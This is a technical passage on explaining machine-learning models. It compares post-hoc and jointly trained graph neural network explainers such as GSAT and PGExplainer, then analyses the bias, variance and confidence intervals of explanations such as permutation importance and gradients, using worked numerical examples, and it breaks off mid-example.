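Miao and colleagues define the best explanation with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. The whole graph $G$ always contains at least as much information about the label $Y$ as any subgraph $G_S$, so the definition needs a limit:

$$\max_{G_S}\; I(G_S; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(G_S; G) \le \gamma$$

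Here $\gamma$ is the most information about the graph that the explanation may retain. Earlier methods usually limit the number of edges instead. Miao and colleagues object that the relevant part of a graph can vary greatly in size. A group that keeps a molecule from dissolving in water may be a single chlorine atom or as large as C₁₀H₉, and a molecule may have several such groups in different places. In BA-2Motifs, if both classes are equally common, the motif provides one bit of information, enough to determine the class, and none about the random graph around it.

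Post-hoc methods take two steps. Developers first train the network $f_\theta$ on whole graphs, and then train or optimise an explainer $g_\phi$ while the network's weights stay at $\tilde\theta$:

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\max_\theta I(f_\theta(G); Y), \qquad \tilde\phi = \arg\max_\phi I(f_{\tilde\theta}(g_\phi(G)); Y) \quad \text{with } g_\phi(G) \in \Omega$$

$\Omega$ is the set of subgraphs that meet the limit. The first step finds a good model without limiting its input. The second step moves from that model to the closest combination of model and explainer that respects the limit, where "closest" means losing the least information about the label. Miao and colleagues call this second step a single projection. It is "single" because the procedure never goes back to adjust $\theta$ for the subgraphs that the explainer selects.

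Joint training adjusts both, and $\tilde\theta$ is one of the options open to it, so its best result can't be worse:

$$\max_{\phi} I(f_{\tilde\theta}(g_\phi(G)); Y) \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\,\phi} I(f_\theta(g_\phi(G)); Y)$$

The two sides are equal if $\tilde\theta$ is also the best choice for subgraphs, so a figure caption in the paper is too strong when it calls the single projection "always suboptimal". The main text states more carefully that post-hoc methods may not come close to the best explanation, and that their quality is roughly assured only if the trained network is near the joint optimum.

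### Networks that misread subgraphs

The argument predicts two kinds of failure. One is that the fixed network misreads the subgraphs, because it learned from whole graphs and subgraphs look different. Suppose a network for BA-2Motifs computes the logit

$$4h + bn + c$$

for the class "house", where $h$ is 1 for a house motif and 0 for a cycle, and $n$ is the number of nodes. If every training graph has 25 nodes, training determines only the sum $25b + c$. The table gives the probability that three such networks assign to the correct class.

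| $b$ | $c$ | Whole graph, either class | House alone ($n=5$) | Cycle alone ($n=5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| −0.08 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| −0.2 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

All three networks make identical predictions in training, but the second classifies a lone five-node cycle with low confidence, and the third classifies it as a house. An explainer could also select different subgraphs for them. In the second network, every additional node raises the probability of a cycle, so an explainer allowed to keep ten nodes can raise it from 0.60 to 0.69 by adding five irrelevant ones. In the first network, these extra nodes don't change the probability.

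Joint training would correct this fault because the predictor would train on the subgraphs too. For the two lone motifs, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.27 with $b = -0.08$ and $c = 0$, but 0.13 with $b = 0$ and $c = -2$. The example also shows that the fault may be milder than the argument implies, because each network still gives the two motifs different outputs, so each output contains the full bit of information about the label. The explainer errs only because it minimises cross-entropy instead of maximising mutual information, and correcting the scores for subgraph size would be enough to fix this.

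Real networks have a similar weakness. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a graph network on BA-2Motifs, where every edge has weight 1, and then changed the weights. Accuracy remained high only while the weights were close to 1. The network misclassified one graph when the motif's edges had weight 0.9 and the other edges 0.3, even though those weights correctly emphasise the motif. Explainers that optimise edge weights evaluate the network on graphs like this throughout the search, so the gradients they follow may be unreliable.

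Chen and colleagues suggest a remedy that leaves the original network in use. They train a surrogate network on the original graphs and reweighted copies, explain the surrogate, and repeat this up to three times with smaller and smaller subgraphs. Explanations improved on five benchmark datasets. To justify explaining a surrogate, they prove that two classifiers with close to the lowest possible error have the same explanation if each graph has only one sufficient subgraph and adding irrelevant parts to the graph doesn't change that subgraph.

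The theorem is compatible with the three networks in the table, which have the same accuracy but could receive different explanations. Its proof defines an explanation as a subgraph that determines the network's prediction for the whole graph, and for all three networks that subgraph is the motif. But a practical explainer has to find the motif by running the network on altered graphs, where the three networks behave differently.

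### Explainers that overfit

The other predicted failure is that the explainer overfits. A network such as PGExplainer can lower its training loss by selecting details that distinguish the training graphs only by accident. On Mutag, Miao and colleagues found that PGExplainer and GraphMask selected the right chemical groups during the first 5 to 10 epochs, while their loss was still high. After that, the loss fell and the explanations got much worse. A user without reference explanations would not know when to stop training.

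GNNExplainer had the opposite problem on BA-2Motifs, where its loss stayed high and its explanations poor. Miao and colleagues attribute this to misread subgraphs.

The curves for Mutag are consistent with overfitting, but they could also arise if the graph network relies partly on atoms outside the two reference groups. An explainer that trains for longer may then correctly learn to select those atoms, which would lower both its loss and its agreement with the reference groups. Measuring the loss on molecules left out of the explainer's training would help to distinguish the two explanations, because overfitting should eventually make that loss rise.

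### Ten seeds

To measure the effect on explanation quality, Miao and colleagues trained ten graph networks per dataset with different seeds and used a different network for each run of a post-hoc explainer. They compared the post-hoc explainers with three jointly trained methods. The first was their own Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), which they trained both from scratch and from a pretrained network. The second, IB-subgraph, has a similar information-based objective but selects subgraphs without random sampling. The third, DIR, looks for parts of the graph whose relation to the label stays the same when the rest changes.

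The metric is the AUC for edges, the probability that a random edge from the reference explanation scores higher than a random edge from outside it. Random scoring would give 50%. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over seeds, in per cent. MNIST-75sp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs. Spurious-Motif has three classes, each with its own motif. In the version shown here, the type of base graph matches the class in 90% of the training graphs but is unrelated to it in the test graphs.

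| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Post-hoc* | | | | |
| GNNExplainer | 67.35 ± 3.29 | 61.98 ± 5.45 | 59.01 ± 2.04 | 58.86 ± 1.93 |
| PGExplainer | 84.59 ± 9.09 | 60.91 ± 17.10 | 69.34 ± 4.32 | 72.34 ± 2.91 |
| GraphMask | 92.54 ± 8.07 | 62.23 ± 9.01 | 73.10 ± 6.41 | 66.68 ± 6.96 |
| *Jointly trained* | | | | |
| IB-subgraph | 86.06 ± 28.37 | 91.04 ± 6.59 | 51.20 ± 5.12 | 47.29 ± 13.39 |
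| DIR | 82.78 ± 10.97 | 64.44 ± 28.81 | 32.35 ± 9.39 | 49.08 ± 3.66 |
| GSAT | 98.74 ± 0.55 | 99.60 ± 0.51 | 83.36 ± 1.02 | 71.97 ± 4.41 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned | 97.43 ± 1.77 | 97.75 ± 0.92 | 83.70 ± 1.46 | 83.59 ± 2.56 |

On Mutag, GSAT's explanations were almost perfect in every run, while PGExplainer's averaged 60.91 with a standard deviation of 17.10. The networks that the post-hoc methods explained were about 90% accurate on Mutag and almost 100% accurate on BA-2Motifs, so poor training can't account for the gap.

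Part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the results to report. They used the last epoch for the post-hoc methods but the epoch with the best validation accuracy for the jointly trained ones. The last epoch is a particularly bad choice for PGExplainer on Mutag, because its explanations were better at earlier epochs. The original PGExplainer paper reported 87.3 on Mutag and 92.6 on BA-2Motifs, using one selected network. Choosing the network and the stopping point could therefore account for up to 26 of the 39 points between PGExplainer and GSAT on Mutag. A user without reference explanations can't make this choice, but the 87.3 result shows that a post-hoc explainer of a fixed network can score much higher than 60.91.

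### Training with random edges

GSAT uses one graph network for two tasks, and only the last layers differ. For each graph, it takes these steps:

1. It processes the whole graph and calculates a probability $p_{uv}$ for each edge from the vectors of the two nodes $u$ and $v$.
2. It keeps each edge with probability $p_{uv}$ and drops it otherwise.
3. It processes the remaining graph and predicts the label.

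The training loss is the cross-entropy of the prediction plus a penalty on the edge probabilities:

$$\beta \sum_{(u,v)} D(p_{uv}, r), \qquad D(p, r) = p \ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

The penalty is zero when every edge has probability $r$, which is usually 0.7. Before multiplying by $\beta$, it is 0.36 for an edge that is certain to be kept and 1.20 for one that is certain to be dropped. An edge's probability therefore rises towards 1 only if randomly dropping the edge would harm the prediction. The other edges stay near 0.7, and the resulting probabilities are used as the explanation. Unlike a limit on size, the penalty doesn't favour small subgraphs, so it can adapt to motifs of different sizes.

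The fine-tuned version starts from the weights of a network trained in the ordinary way and continues training with the GSAT loss. It scored almost 12 points more than GSAT trained from scratch on Spurious-Motif, but slightly less on Mutag. It addresses the complaint about a single projection because it adjusts the network to the subgraphs. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the explanation describes the new network. A bank therefore can't use it to explain a decision its current model has already made.

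### What the theorem assumes

Miao and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the subgraph that determines the label is an optimal explanation. Suppose that each graph contains a subgraph $G_S^*$ with $Y = f(G_S^*) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is invertible and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the graph. They rewrite the objective as

$$I(G_S;Y) - \beta I(G_S;G) = (1-\beta)\, I(G;Y) - (1-\beta)\, I(G;Y \mid G_S) - \beta\, I(G;G_S \mid Y)$$

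The first term on the right doesn't depend on the explanation. The other two reduce the total unless they are zero. $I(G;Y \mid G_S)$ is zero when the rest of the graph adds no information about the label, and $I(G;G_S \mid Y)$ is zero when the label determines the explanation. According to the theorem, both are zero for $G_S^*$, so it is optimal for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, even if other parts of the graph are correlated with the label.

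Invertibility is a demanding assumption because it allows only one pattern per label. Mutag doesn't satisfy it, since either NO₂ or NH₂ can make a molecule mutagenic, and the label isn't enough to identify which one is responsible. The solubility example doesn't satisfy it either, because several groups can make a molecule soluble.

The proof also fails when there is noise. Suppose two motifs are equally common and 10% of the labels are wrong. The label no longer determines the motif, so the last term isn't zero. The motif has 0.53 bits of information about the label and 1 bit about the graph, so its value is $0.53 - \beta$. If $\beta$ is above 0.53, this value is negative, and an empty explanation is better because its value is 0. The theorem holds for every $\beta$ up to 1 only if the label determines the subgraph despite the noise.

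Even without noise, there can be more than one best explanation. On BA-2Motifs, an explainer could select only the triangular roof of each house and a single edge of each cycle. This selection also identifies the class and reveals nothing else about the graph, so it has the same value as the complete motifs. Training can also fail to find an optimal subgraph. Spurious-Motif meets the assumptions, because the motif alone determines the label without noise, but GSAT scored only about 72 on it.

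### Separating the network's seed from the explainer's

Miao and colleagues attribute the large standard deviations of the post-hoc methods to sensitivity to the network being explained. But each run in their experiment used both a new network and a new explainer seed, so the deviations include variation from both. The crossed design described earlier, which runs several explainer seeds on every network, would have separated the two.

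In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2024) explained one fixed network three times with each method, changing only the explainer's seed. They kept the ten highest-scored edges from each run and calculated the Jaccard index for each pair of runs. In another experiment, they changed the network's architecture and compared the results with those for the original. The table gives the range of values for two collections of molecules, Mutag (188 molecules) and Mutagenicity (4,337). RCExplainer looks for edges whose removal would change the prediction.

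| Explainer | Data | Only the explainer's seed changed | Network architecture changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | Mutag | 0.50–0.54 | 0.57–0.69 |
| PGExplainer | Mutagenicity | 0.62–0.75 | 0.60–0.65 |
| GNNExplainer | Mutag | 0.57–0.58 | 0.55–0.57 |
| GNNExplainer | Mutagenicity | 0.46–0.47 | 0.42–0.43 |
| RCExplainer | Mutag | 0.86–0.92 | 0.47–0.76 |
| RCExplainer | Mutagenicity | 0.71–0.75 | 0.46–0.56 |

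With PGExplainer on Mutag, about three of the ten edges changed when only the explainer's seed did. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because a molecule in this collection has only about 20 bonds on average, and two random choices of ten would have an index of about 0.34. GNNExplainer's explanations changed hardly more with a completely different network architecture than with a new explainer seed. Much of the variation in these two methods therefore comes from the explainer, which may also partly account for the deviations Miao and colleagues reported. RCExplainer's explanations of a single network, by contrast, agree well, so the drop in agreement after a change of architecture probably reflects real differences between the networks.

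Noise from the explainer can be reduced without retraining the network. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) measured how much the six highest-scored edges differed across five runs of each explainer on Tree-Grid, a dataset with grid-shaped motifs. The average distance was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. The distances fell to 2.21 and 0.13 when the researchers also required the network's internal vectors for the explanation to match those for the original graph.

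Retraining the network with a different seed can also change the explanation, by an amount that depends heavily on the architecture and the data. *GRAFT* (2026) ranks the node features that a graph network relies on across a whole dataset and compares the selections for networks with different seeds. The overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.90 for one architecture on Cora, a citation network of scientific papers, but only 0.11 for another on CiteSeer, a similar dataset.

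### Perfect accuracy on random graphs

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, chose a task on which every network was 100% accurate. The networks had to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes. Erdős–Rényi graphs have edges placed at random, while Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, with new nodes more likely to link to nodes that already have many neighbours. They trained three architectures with one to four layers and gave them four features for each node: its number of neighbours (degree), the average degree of its neighbours, how often its neighbours link to each other, and its core number. A node's core number is the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a part of the graph where every node has at least $k$ neighbours within that part.

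GNNExplainer can score features as well as edges, and its feature scores changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the vectors and the random seed. Only the low score for links between neighbours was fairly constant. The scores also varied when Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov classified randomised versions of four real networks, including the internet and US airports. They suggest that the seed may matter because the retrained network uses the features differently, or because GNNExplainer finds another solution for the same network. Their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities and compares the original seed with only one other, but it does show that explanations can disagree even when accuracy is perfect.

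They also criticize GNNExplainer for often not ranking degree as the most important feature, since the two kinds of graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed. This objection is weaker because a network could classify the graphs perfectly by core number alone. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node adds three links, almost every node has a core number of 3, while core numbers in an Erdős–Rényi graph vary. If the network relied on core number, an explanation that ranked it first would be correct.

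### The cause of the label and the reasoning of the network

The same problem affects the comparison with GSAT. Miao and colleagues score every method by how well it finds the known cause of the label, whereas Kosan and colleagues define a post-hoc explainer's task as finding the smallest subgraph for which the network makes the same prediction as for the whole graph. As with localisation scores for images, a perfect explanation gets a low score if the network relies on something other than the known cause.

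This almost certainly happened on Spurious-Motif. The ordinary networks that the post-hoc methods explained were only 38.6% accurate on the test graphs, where guessing would give 33%. A network that recognised the motifs would have been far more accurate, so these networks must have relied mostly on the base graph. An accurate explanation of them should emphasise the base graph and get a low AUC, so GNNExplainer's score of 58.86 is not evidence that it explained its networks badly.

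Fine-tuned GSAT got the highest explanation score on Spurious-Motif, 83.59, but its accuracy was just 39.7%. It ranked the motif's edges highly and still misclassified most of the graphs. One likely reason is that the penalty leaves unimportant edges with a probability near 0.7, so most of the base graph remains available to the predictor. The explanation then shows where the cause of the label is, but not what the prediction depends on. GSAT trained from scratch had a lower explanation score but a somewhat higher accuracy, 44.2%.

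Even on BA-2Motifs, a network need not use the whole motif. A house has six edges and a five-node cycle has five, so if the base graphs all have the same number of edges, a network could classify the graphs by counting edges. It could also detect only houses and classify every other graph as a cycle, as the network with $b = 0$ and $c = -2$ would do if $h$ were 0 for every graph without a house. That network would still predict "cycle" if the cycle were removed, so an explanation that highlighted the cycle would be wrong about the network. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists the design of synthetic data as one of three common sources of error in evaluations, along with the scores and the final presentation of the explanations.

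*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) raises the same objection to reference explanations, and so does *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, as its title indicates. A general analysis of errors is needed to answer the separate question of how much an imperfect network limits what any explanation can reveal about the cause.

Experiments by Kosan and colleagues suggest that real graphs often have more than one sufficient subgraph. They removed the explanatory subgraph from every graph, retrained the network on what was left, and often got similar accuracy. *GNNX-BENCH* concludes that explainers capture only some of the signals in the data, and suggests joint training as a possible solution to both this limitation and the instability. But if several subgraphs each determine the label, the assumption of a single cause fails, and joint training must also select among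 them.

### Jointly trained methods that are unstable

The ten-seed experiment shows that joint training doesn't guarantee stable explanations. IB-subgraph had a standard deviation of 28.37 points on BA-2Motifs, and DIR had 28.81 on Mutag, both larger than any post-hoc method's. IB-subgraph was run with only five seeds because each run took so long, but DIR was run with all ten. On MNIST-75sp, DIR scored 32.35, well below chance, so it usually ranked the background above the digit.

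GSAT's advantage depends on more than joint training. When Miao and colleagues replaced the random dropping of edges with fixed weights but kept the penalty, the score on Spurious-Motif fell from 71.97 to 55.27. The modified method still trained the predictor and the explainer together, but it did worse than all three post-hoc methods, both here and at two weaker levels of spurious correlation. Removing only the penalty reduced the score to 66.31. The experiment supports GSAT's particular way of limiting information much more than the general claim that joint training is needed.

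Later research found that jointly trained graph networks also give different explanations when only the seed changes. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) attribute this to redundancy. If the penalty on explanation size is weak, the method can give high scores to edges that the prediction doesn't need, and these edges differ between runs. They report that redundancy is hard to eliminate, but that combining explanations from several models reduces its effects.

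A developer can't simply increase the penalty to remove redundancy, because a stronger penalty can cause other problems. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, varied the penalty for SMGNN, a jointly trained method that limits the total edge weight. On BA-2Motifs, accuracy was about 95–97% with weak penalties but fell to 81% with the strongest. Scores for edges in the motif also depended more on changes in the surrounding edges.

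In the same study, networks trained jointly with GSAT, SMGNN and two other methods produced somewhat different explanations when given their own explanations as input, even though joint training had trained them to predict from weighted graphs. The new input changed the weights of the edges around each node, which changed the node vectors from which the network computes its edge scores. Edges in the motif mostly kept their scores, while some of the unimportant edges did not. Tai and colleagues use this difference to correct the explanation by lowering the scores of unstable edges. The correction needs one more pass through the network and no retraining, and it consistently improved explanation quality.

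Another remedy is to train the network to reproduce its own explanation. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues first train all parts of a network together, then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the rest with a loss on the difference between the first and second explanation. In an example with five independently trained SMGNN networks, the explanations varied considerably and often included irrelevant edges. After fine-tuning, they were more alike and closer to the human annotations.

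Agreement and a good match with the annotations don't prove that a jointly trained explanation describes its own predictor. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* shows that many jointly trained graph networks can reach the lowest possible error with explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels. For example, the predictor and explainer can develop a code in which the choice of edges signals the class, even if those edges are unrelated to its cause. Developers who choose joint training therefore have to test its explanations against the network's behaviour, as they would with a post-hoc explainer.

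## What an imperfect model allows an explanation to recover

As with the graph networks, an explainer can describe an imperfect model exactly and still be wrong about the cause of the label. To analyse this gap, researchers treat the explanation of a trained model as an estimate of the one they would get for the best possible predictor.

### Three sources of error

The ideal predictor $f^*$ is the function of the features with the lowest expected loss. For squared error, it gives the average label for each combination of features. Let $\phi^*$ be the score that an explainer gives one feature of one input when it explains $f^*$ without sampling noise, and let $\hat\phi$ be the score it gives when it explains a trained model $\hat f$. Over training sets, training seeds and explainer seeds, the expected squared error is

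$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\phi - \phi^*)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi] - \phi^*\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi \mid \hat f]\big)}_{\text{learner variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big(\mathrm{Var}[\hat\phi \mid \hat f]\big)}_{\text{sampling variance}}$$

The bias is the difference between the average score over all training runs and the ideal score. It can arise because the model class can't represent $f^*$, or because weight decay pulls every run in the same direction. The other two terms are, as before, the variance from retraining the model and the variance from the explainer's random draws.

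The learner variance here includes the effect of drawing new training data, so experiments that change only the seed measure just part of it. For example, a support vector machine gives almost the same explanations with every seed but would give different ones with a new sample of data.

The example with two identical features shows how bias and learner variance differ. Every run predicts $2t$ for the input $(t, t)$, but the attribution for the first feature at $(1, 1)$ varies between runs, with a mean of 1 and a variance of $\sigma^2/2$. Suppose the first feature alone causes the label, so the ideal score is 2. With $\sigma = 1$, the squared bias is 1 and the learner variance is 0.5. Weight decay removes the learner variance, so every run gives the same wrong score of 1. If both features contribute equally, the ideal score is 1 and there is no bias. The data look the same in both cases,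 so nobody can calculate the bias from them.

### Confidence intervals from refitted models

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, apply this decomposition to two explanations that describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Partial dependence is the average prediction when one feature has a chosen value and the others vary. Permutation importance is the rise in loss when random draws replace a feature's values:

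$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat f(x, X_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad \mathrm{PFI} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{\text{rest}}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big]$$

The random draws can ignore the other features, like interventional SHAP, or depend on them, like observational SHAP.

A confidence interval computed from one model reflects only the sampling variance. With more evaluation data, it shrinks towards that model's own value, which may be far from the ideal one. In the loan example, where repayment depends on income but not on tax, permuting tax raises the loss of $f_A$ by 0 and that of $f_B$ by 1.92. With enough data, the intervals around these two values would be too narrow to overlap, and the one for $f_B$ would exclude the ideal value of 0.

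To include the learner variance, Molnar and colleagues refit the model:

1. Draw about 15 training sets from the data, for example by taking a random 63.2% of the examples each time.
2. Train a model on each set and compute its explanation on the examples left out.
3. Average the $m$ results, and estimate the variance of the average as $\left(\frac{1}{m} + c\right) S^2$, where $S^2$ is the variance of the results between models.
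4. Form an interval from the $t$-distribution with $m - 1$ degrees of freedom.

The correction $c$ is the number of test examples divided by the number of training examples. It is needed because the training sets share examples, which makes the refitted models more alike than models trained on fresh data would be. With 15 refits and 63.2% of the data used for training, $c$ is 0.58 and $1/m$ is 0.07, so the correction makes the intervals about three times as wide.

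The researchers tested the intervals on simulated data from two known processes, one linear and one nonlinear, and repeated each experiment 10,000 times. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the correct value for the linear process, with 1,000 examples and training sets drawn with replacement.

| Model | Partial dependence, uncorrected | Partial dependence, corrected | Permutation importance, uncorrected | Permutation importance, corrected |
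|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Random forest | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Decision tree | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

When each refit used fresh data, coverage was 94–95% in every setting, so the shortfall comes from reusing examples. The correction is rough because it assumes that the similarity of two models depends only on how many examples they share. Coverage worsened as the number of refits rose from 2 to 30, because extra refits narrow the interval without adding data. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits.

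Leaving out the sampling variance also makes intervals too narrow. In another simulation, a linear model had the correct form, but intervals based only on the uncertainty of its coefficients covered the partial dependence about 35% of the time. Intervals from refitting the model covered it 95% of the time.

In the table, "correct value" means the average explanation over training runs, not the explanation of the ideal predictor. Linear regressions on fresh data therefore reached about 95% coverage even for the nonlinear process, although their average explanation is wrong there because a straight line can't follow the curved effect of one of the features. Refitting measures variance but can't reveal an error that every refit shares.

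Partial dependence is unbiased if the models are right on average, because it is an average prediction and therefore linear in the model. Permutation importance is not linear in the model and needs stronger conditions. Runs A and B from the example with two identical features, $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$, average to $x_1 + x_2$. If that is the ideal predictor and the features have variance 1, permuting the first feature should raise the squared error by 2. It raises the error of run A by 4.5 and that of run B by 0.5, so the average is 2.5, which is 0.5 too high. Molnar and colleagues prove that this bias disappears for squared loss if the random draws preserve the relation between the features and the models are right on average. The last condition is hard to test, and methods such as the lasso are designed to violate it to reduce variance.

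They also applied the method to medical records of 918 people, using random forests to predict heart disease. A single forest ranked cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram highly. The average over 15 refits instead placed sex and a measurement taken during exercise just behind the two leading features, which were the slope of part of the electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain. Only the two leading features had intervals that excluded zero. A small bump in the partial dependence on age, at around 50, became smoother after averaging, so it was partly due to chance in the single fit.

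Errors can also enter before training. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, extended the method to SHAP importance and to data with missing values. They deleted 40% of the values in a dataset of 1,599 red wines. Filling each gap with the feature's average raised the squared error of the quality predictions only from 0.41 to 0.48, but it greatly understated the importance of alcohol. Drawing several plausible values for each gap gave an error of 0.42 and, in their simulations, avoided most of this underestimation.

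### Which questions a model can answer about the data

An explanation can estimate a quantity only if that quantity exists. The average label is undefined for combinations of features that never occur, such as a person two metres tall who weighs four kilograms. Molnar and colleagues point out that if an explainer evaluates the model on such inputs, the ideal value of its explanation may also be undefined.

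In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) start from the question rather than the explainer. A researcher states the question as a property of the data, then checks whether the ideal predictor, together with the distribution of the features, would answer it. The researcher applies the same calculation to a trained model and estimates the error only after this check. The paper separates this use of explanations from a model audit, in which an auditor may have good reason to try unrealistic inputs.

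Its worked example asks how pupils' mathematics grades relate to their grades in Portuguese. The answer is the average mathematics grade at each Portuguese grade, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p]$. A neural network that uses all the recorded attributes of a pupil can supply it, because averaging the ideal predictor over pupils with the same Portuguese grade gives exactly this quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(X) \mid X_p\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p]$$

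Averaging over all pupils regardless of their Portuguese grade would not, in general. For grades between 8 and 17 (out of 20), the confidence intervals from refitted networks were narrow. Outside this range, where there were few pupils, the intervals were wide, mostly because of differences between the networks rather than sampling noise.

A researcher could also answer this question without a network, by averaging the recorded mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this and recommend a model mainly where features are easy to collect but labels are not, for example because the outcome is in the future. They also stress that the ideal predictor captures associations, not causes, so even a perfect answer would not show whether extra lessons in Portuguese raise mathematics grades.

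### Importance that does not depend on one model

Permutation importance describes a particular model, so it changes when training produces a different one. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define importance as a property of the population instead. Let $V(f)$ measure how well $f$ predicts, let $f^*$ be the best predictor that uses all the features, and let $f^*_{-s}$ be the best one that does without the features in the set $s$. The importance of $s$ is

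$$\psi_s = V(f^*) - V(f^*_{-s})$$

$V$ can be accuracy, the AUC or $R^2$ (the share of the label's variance that the predictions account for). To estimate $\psi_s$, the researcher trains one model with the features and one without them, then compares the two on data that neither was trained on.

In the loan example with $R^2$, income has an importance of 0.02, tax has 0, and the two together have 0.50. These figures describe repayment in the population of applicants, whichever model the lender trains, and they correctly show that tax is redundant. But income's importance is small even though it determines everything predictable about repayment, because tax can almost replace it. If two features were identical, each would have an importance of 0. The measure is how much predictive performance drops without a feature, so closely related features need to be assessed as a group.

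This kind of importance tolerates errors in the model well. For $R^2$, the loss from using an imperfect $\hat f$ is

$$V(f^*) - V(\hat f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X) - f^*(X))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Because $f^*$ maximizes $V$, a small departure from it lowers $V$ only in proportion to the departure's square. If a model's predictions typically differ from those of $f^*$ by a tenth of the label's standard deviation, $V$ falls by only 0.01. Williamson and colleagues prove that the estimated importance is approximately normal with a known variance when the models approach the ideal predictors fast enough and the true importance isn't zero. When it is zero, the usual confidence intervals fail, so the researchers estimate the two terms on separate parts of the data.

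A small absolute error can still be large compared with a small importance. Suppose training on both features returns $f_B$, which uses only tax and has an $R^2$ of 0.48 instead of 0.50. The model without income also reaches 0.48, so income's estimated importance is 0, while its true importance is 0.02.

### When a small prediction error guarantees a small explanation error

Some explanations, such as population importance, are accurate whenever the predictions are. Freiesleben and colleagues make this a general requirement for explanations used to learn about data. The explanation must depend continuously on the model, so that a model close enough to the ideal predictor has an explanation close to the ideal one. Whether an explanation method meets this requirement depends on how closeness is measured.

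Take the strictest measure first, a small error on every possible input. Let the ideal predictor be $f^*(x) = x_1 + x_2$, and suppose training produces

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01 \sin\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

The predictions never differ by more than 0.01. But the ripple is steep, because differentiating the sine multiplies it by 1,000:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 1 + 10\cos\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = 1 - 10\cos\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

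At $(1, 1)$ the cosine is 1, so the gradient is $(11, -9)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, which gives the second feature the wrong sign. A ripple of the same height but a higher frequency would make the gradient error even larger, so a bound on the prediction error alone cannot limit the gradient error.

Integrated gradients from $(0, 0)$ fail in the same way. The path to $(1, 1)$ follows the line $x_1 = x_2$, so the cosine is 1 throughout and the attribution is again $(11, -9)$. The scores add up to the correct total of 2, but that total doesn't determine the split between the two inputs. From the baseline $(0.5, 0)$, the path crosses the ripples and their contributions nearly cancel, so the scores are 0.495 and 1.009, close to the ideal 0.5 and 1.

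Occlusion compares outputs directly. Replacing the first feature with 0 changes the output by

$$f(1, 1) - f(0, 1) = 2 - \big(1 + 0.01\sin(-1000)\big) \approx 1.008$$

and replacing the second changes it by 0.992. Both are within 0.01 of the ideal score of 1. In general, if a model's error never exceeds $\epsilon$, the error in an occlusion score is at most $2\epsilon$, because the score is a difference between two outputs. The same bound holds for interventional SHAP, which averages such differences.

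Gradients are also accurate if the prediction error is small and varies smoothly. If the error never exceeds $\epsilon$ and its second derivative with respect to a feature never exceeds $K$, then the error in that feature's gradient is at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon K}$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 1$, this is 0.14. In the ripple example, $K$ is 10,000 and the bound is 14, which is consistent with the actual error of 10. The bound doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because they have kinks where the second derivative doesn't exist.

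SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, would fix the ripple example but add sampling variance. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature, the expected average is almost exactly $(1, 1)$. But the gradient at a single noisy copy ranges from −9 to 11, so an average over 50 copies still has a standard deviation of about 1. It takes about 5,000 copies to reduce this to 0.1.

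### Models that are accurate only on the data

No one can check a model on every possible input. Test data show only that its error is small on average over inputs like those in the data, and this weaker condition does not guarantee that occlusion gives an accurate explanation.

Suppose the two features almost always agree, with a difference that has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001, and that training produces

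$$g(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$$

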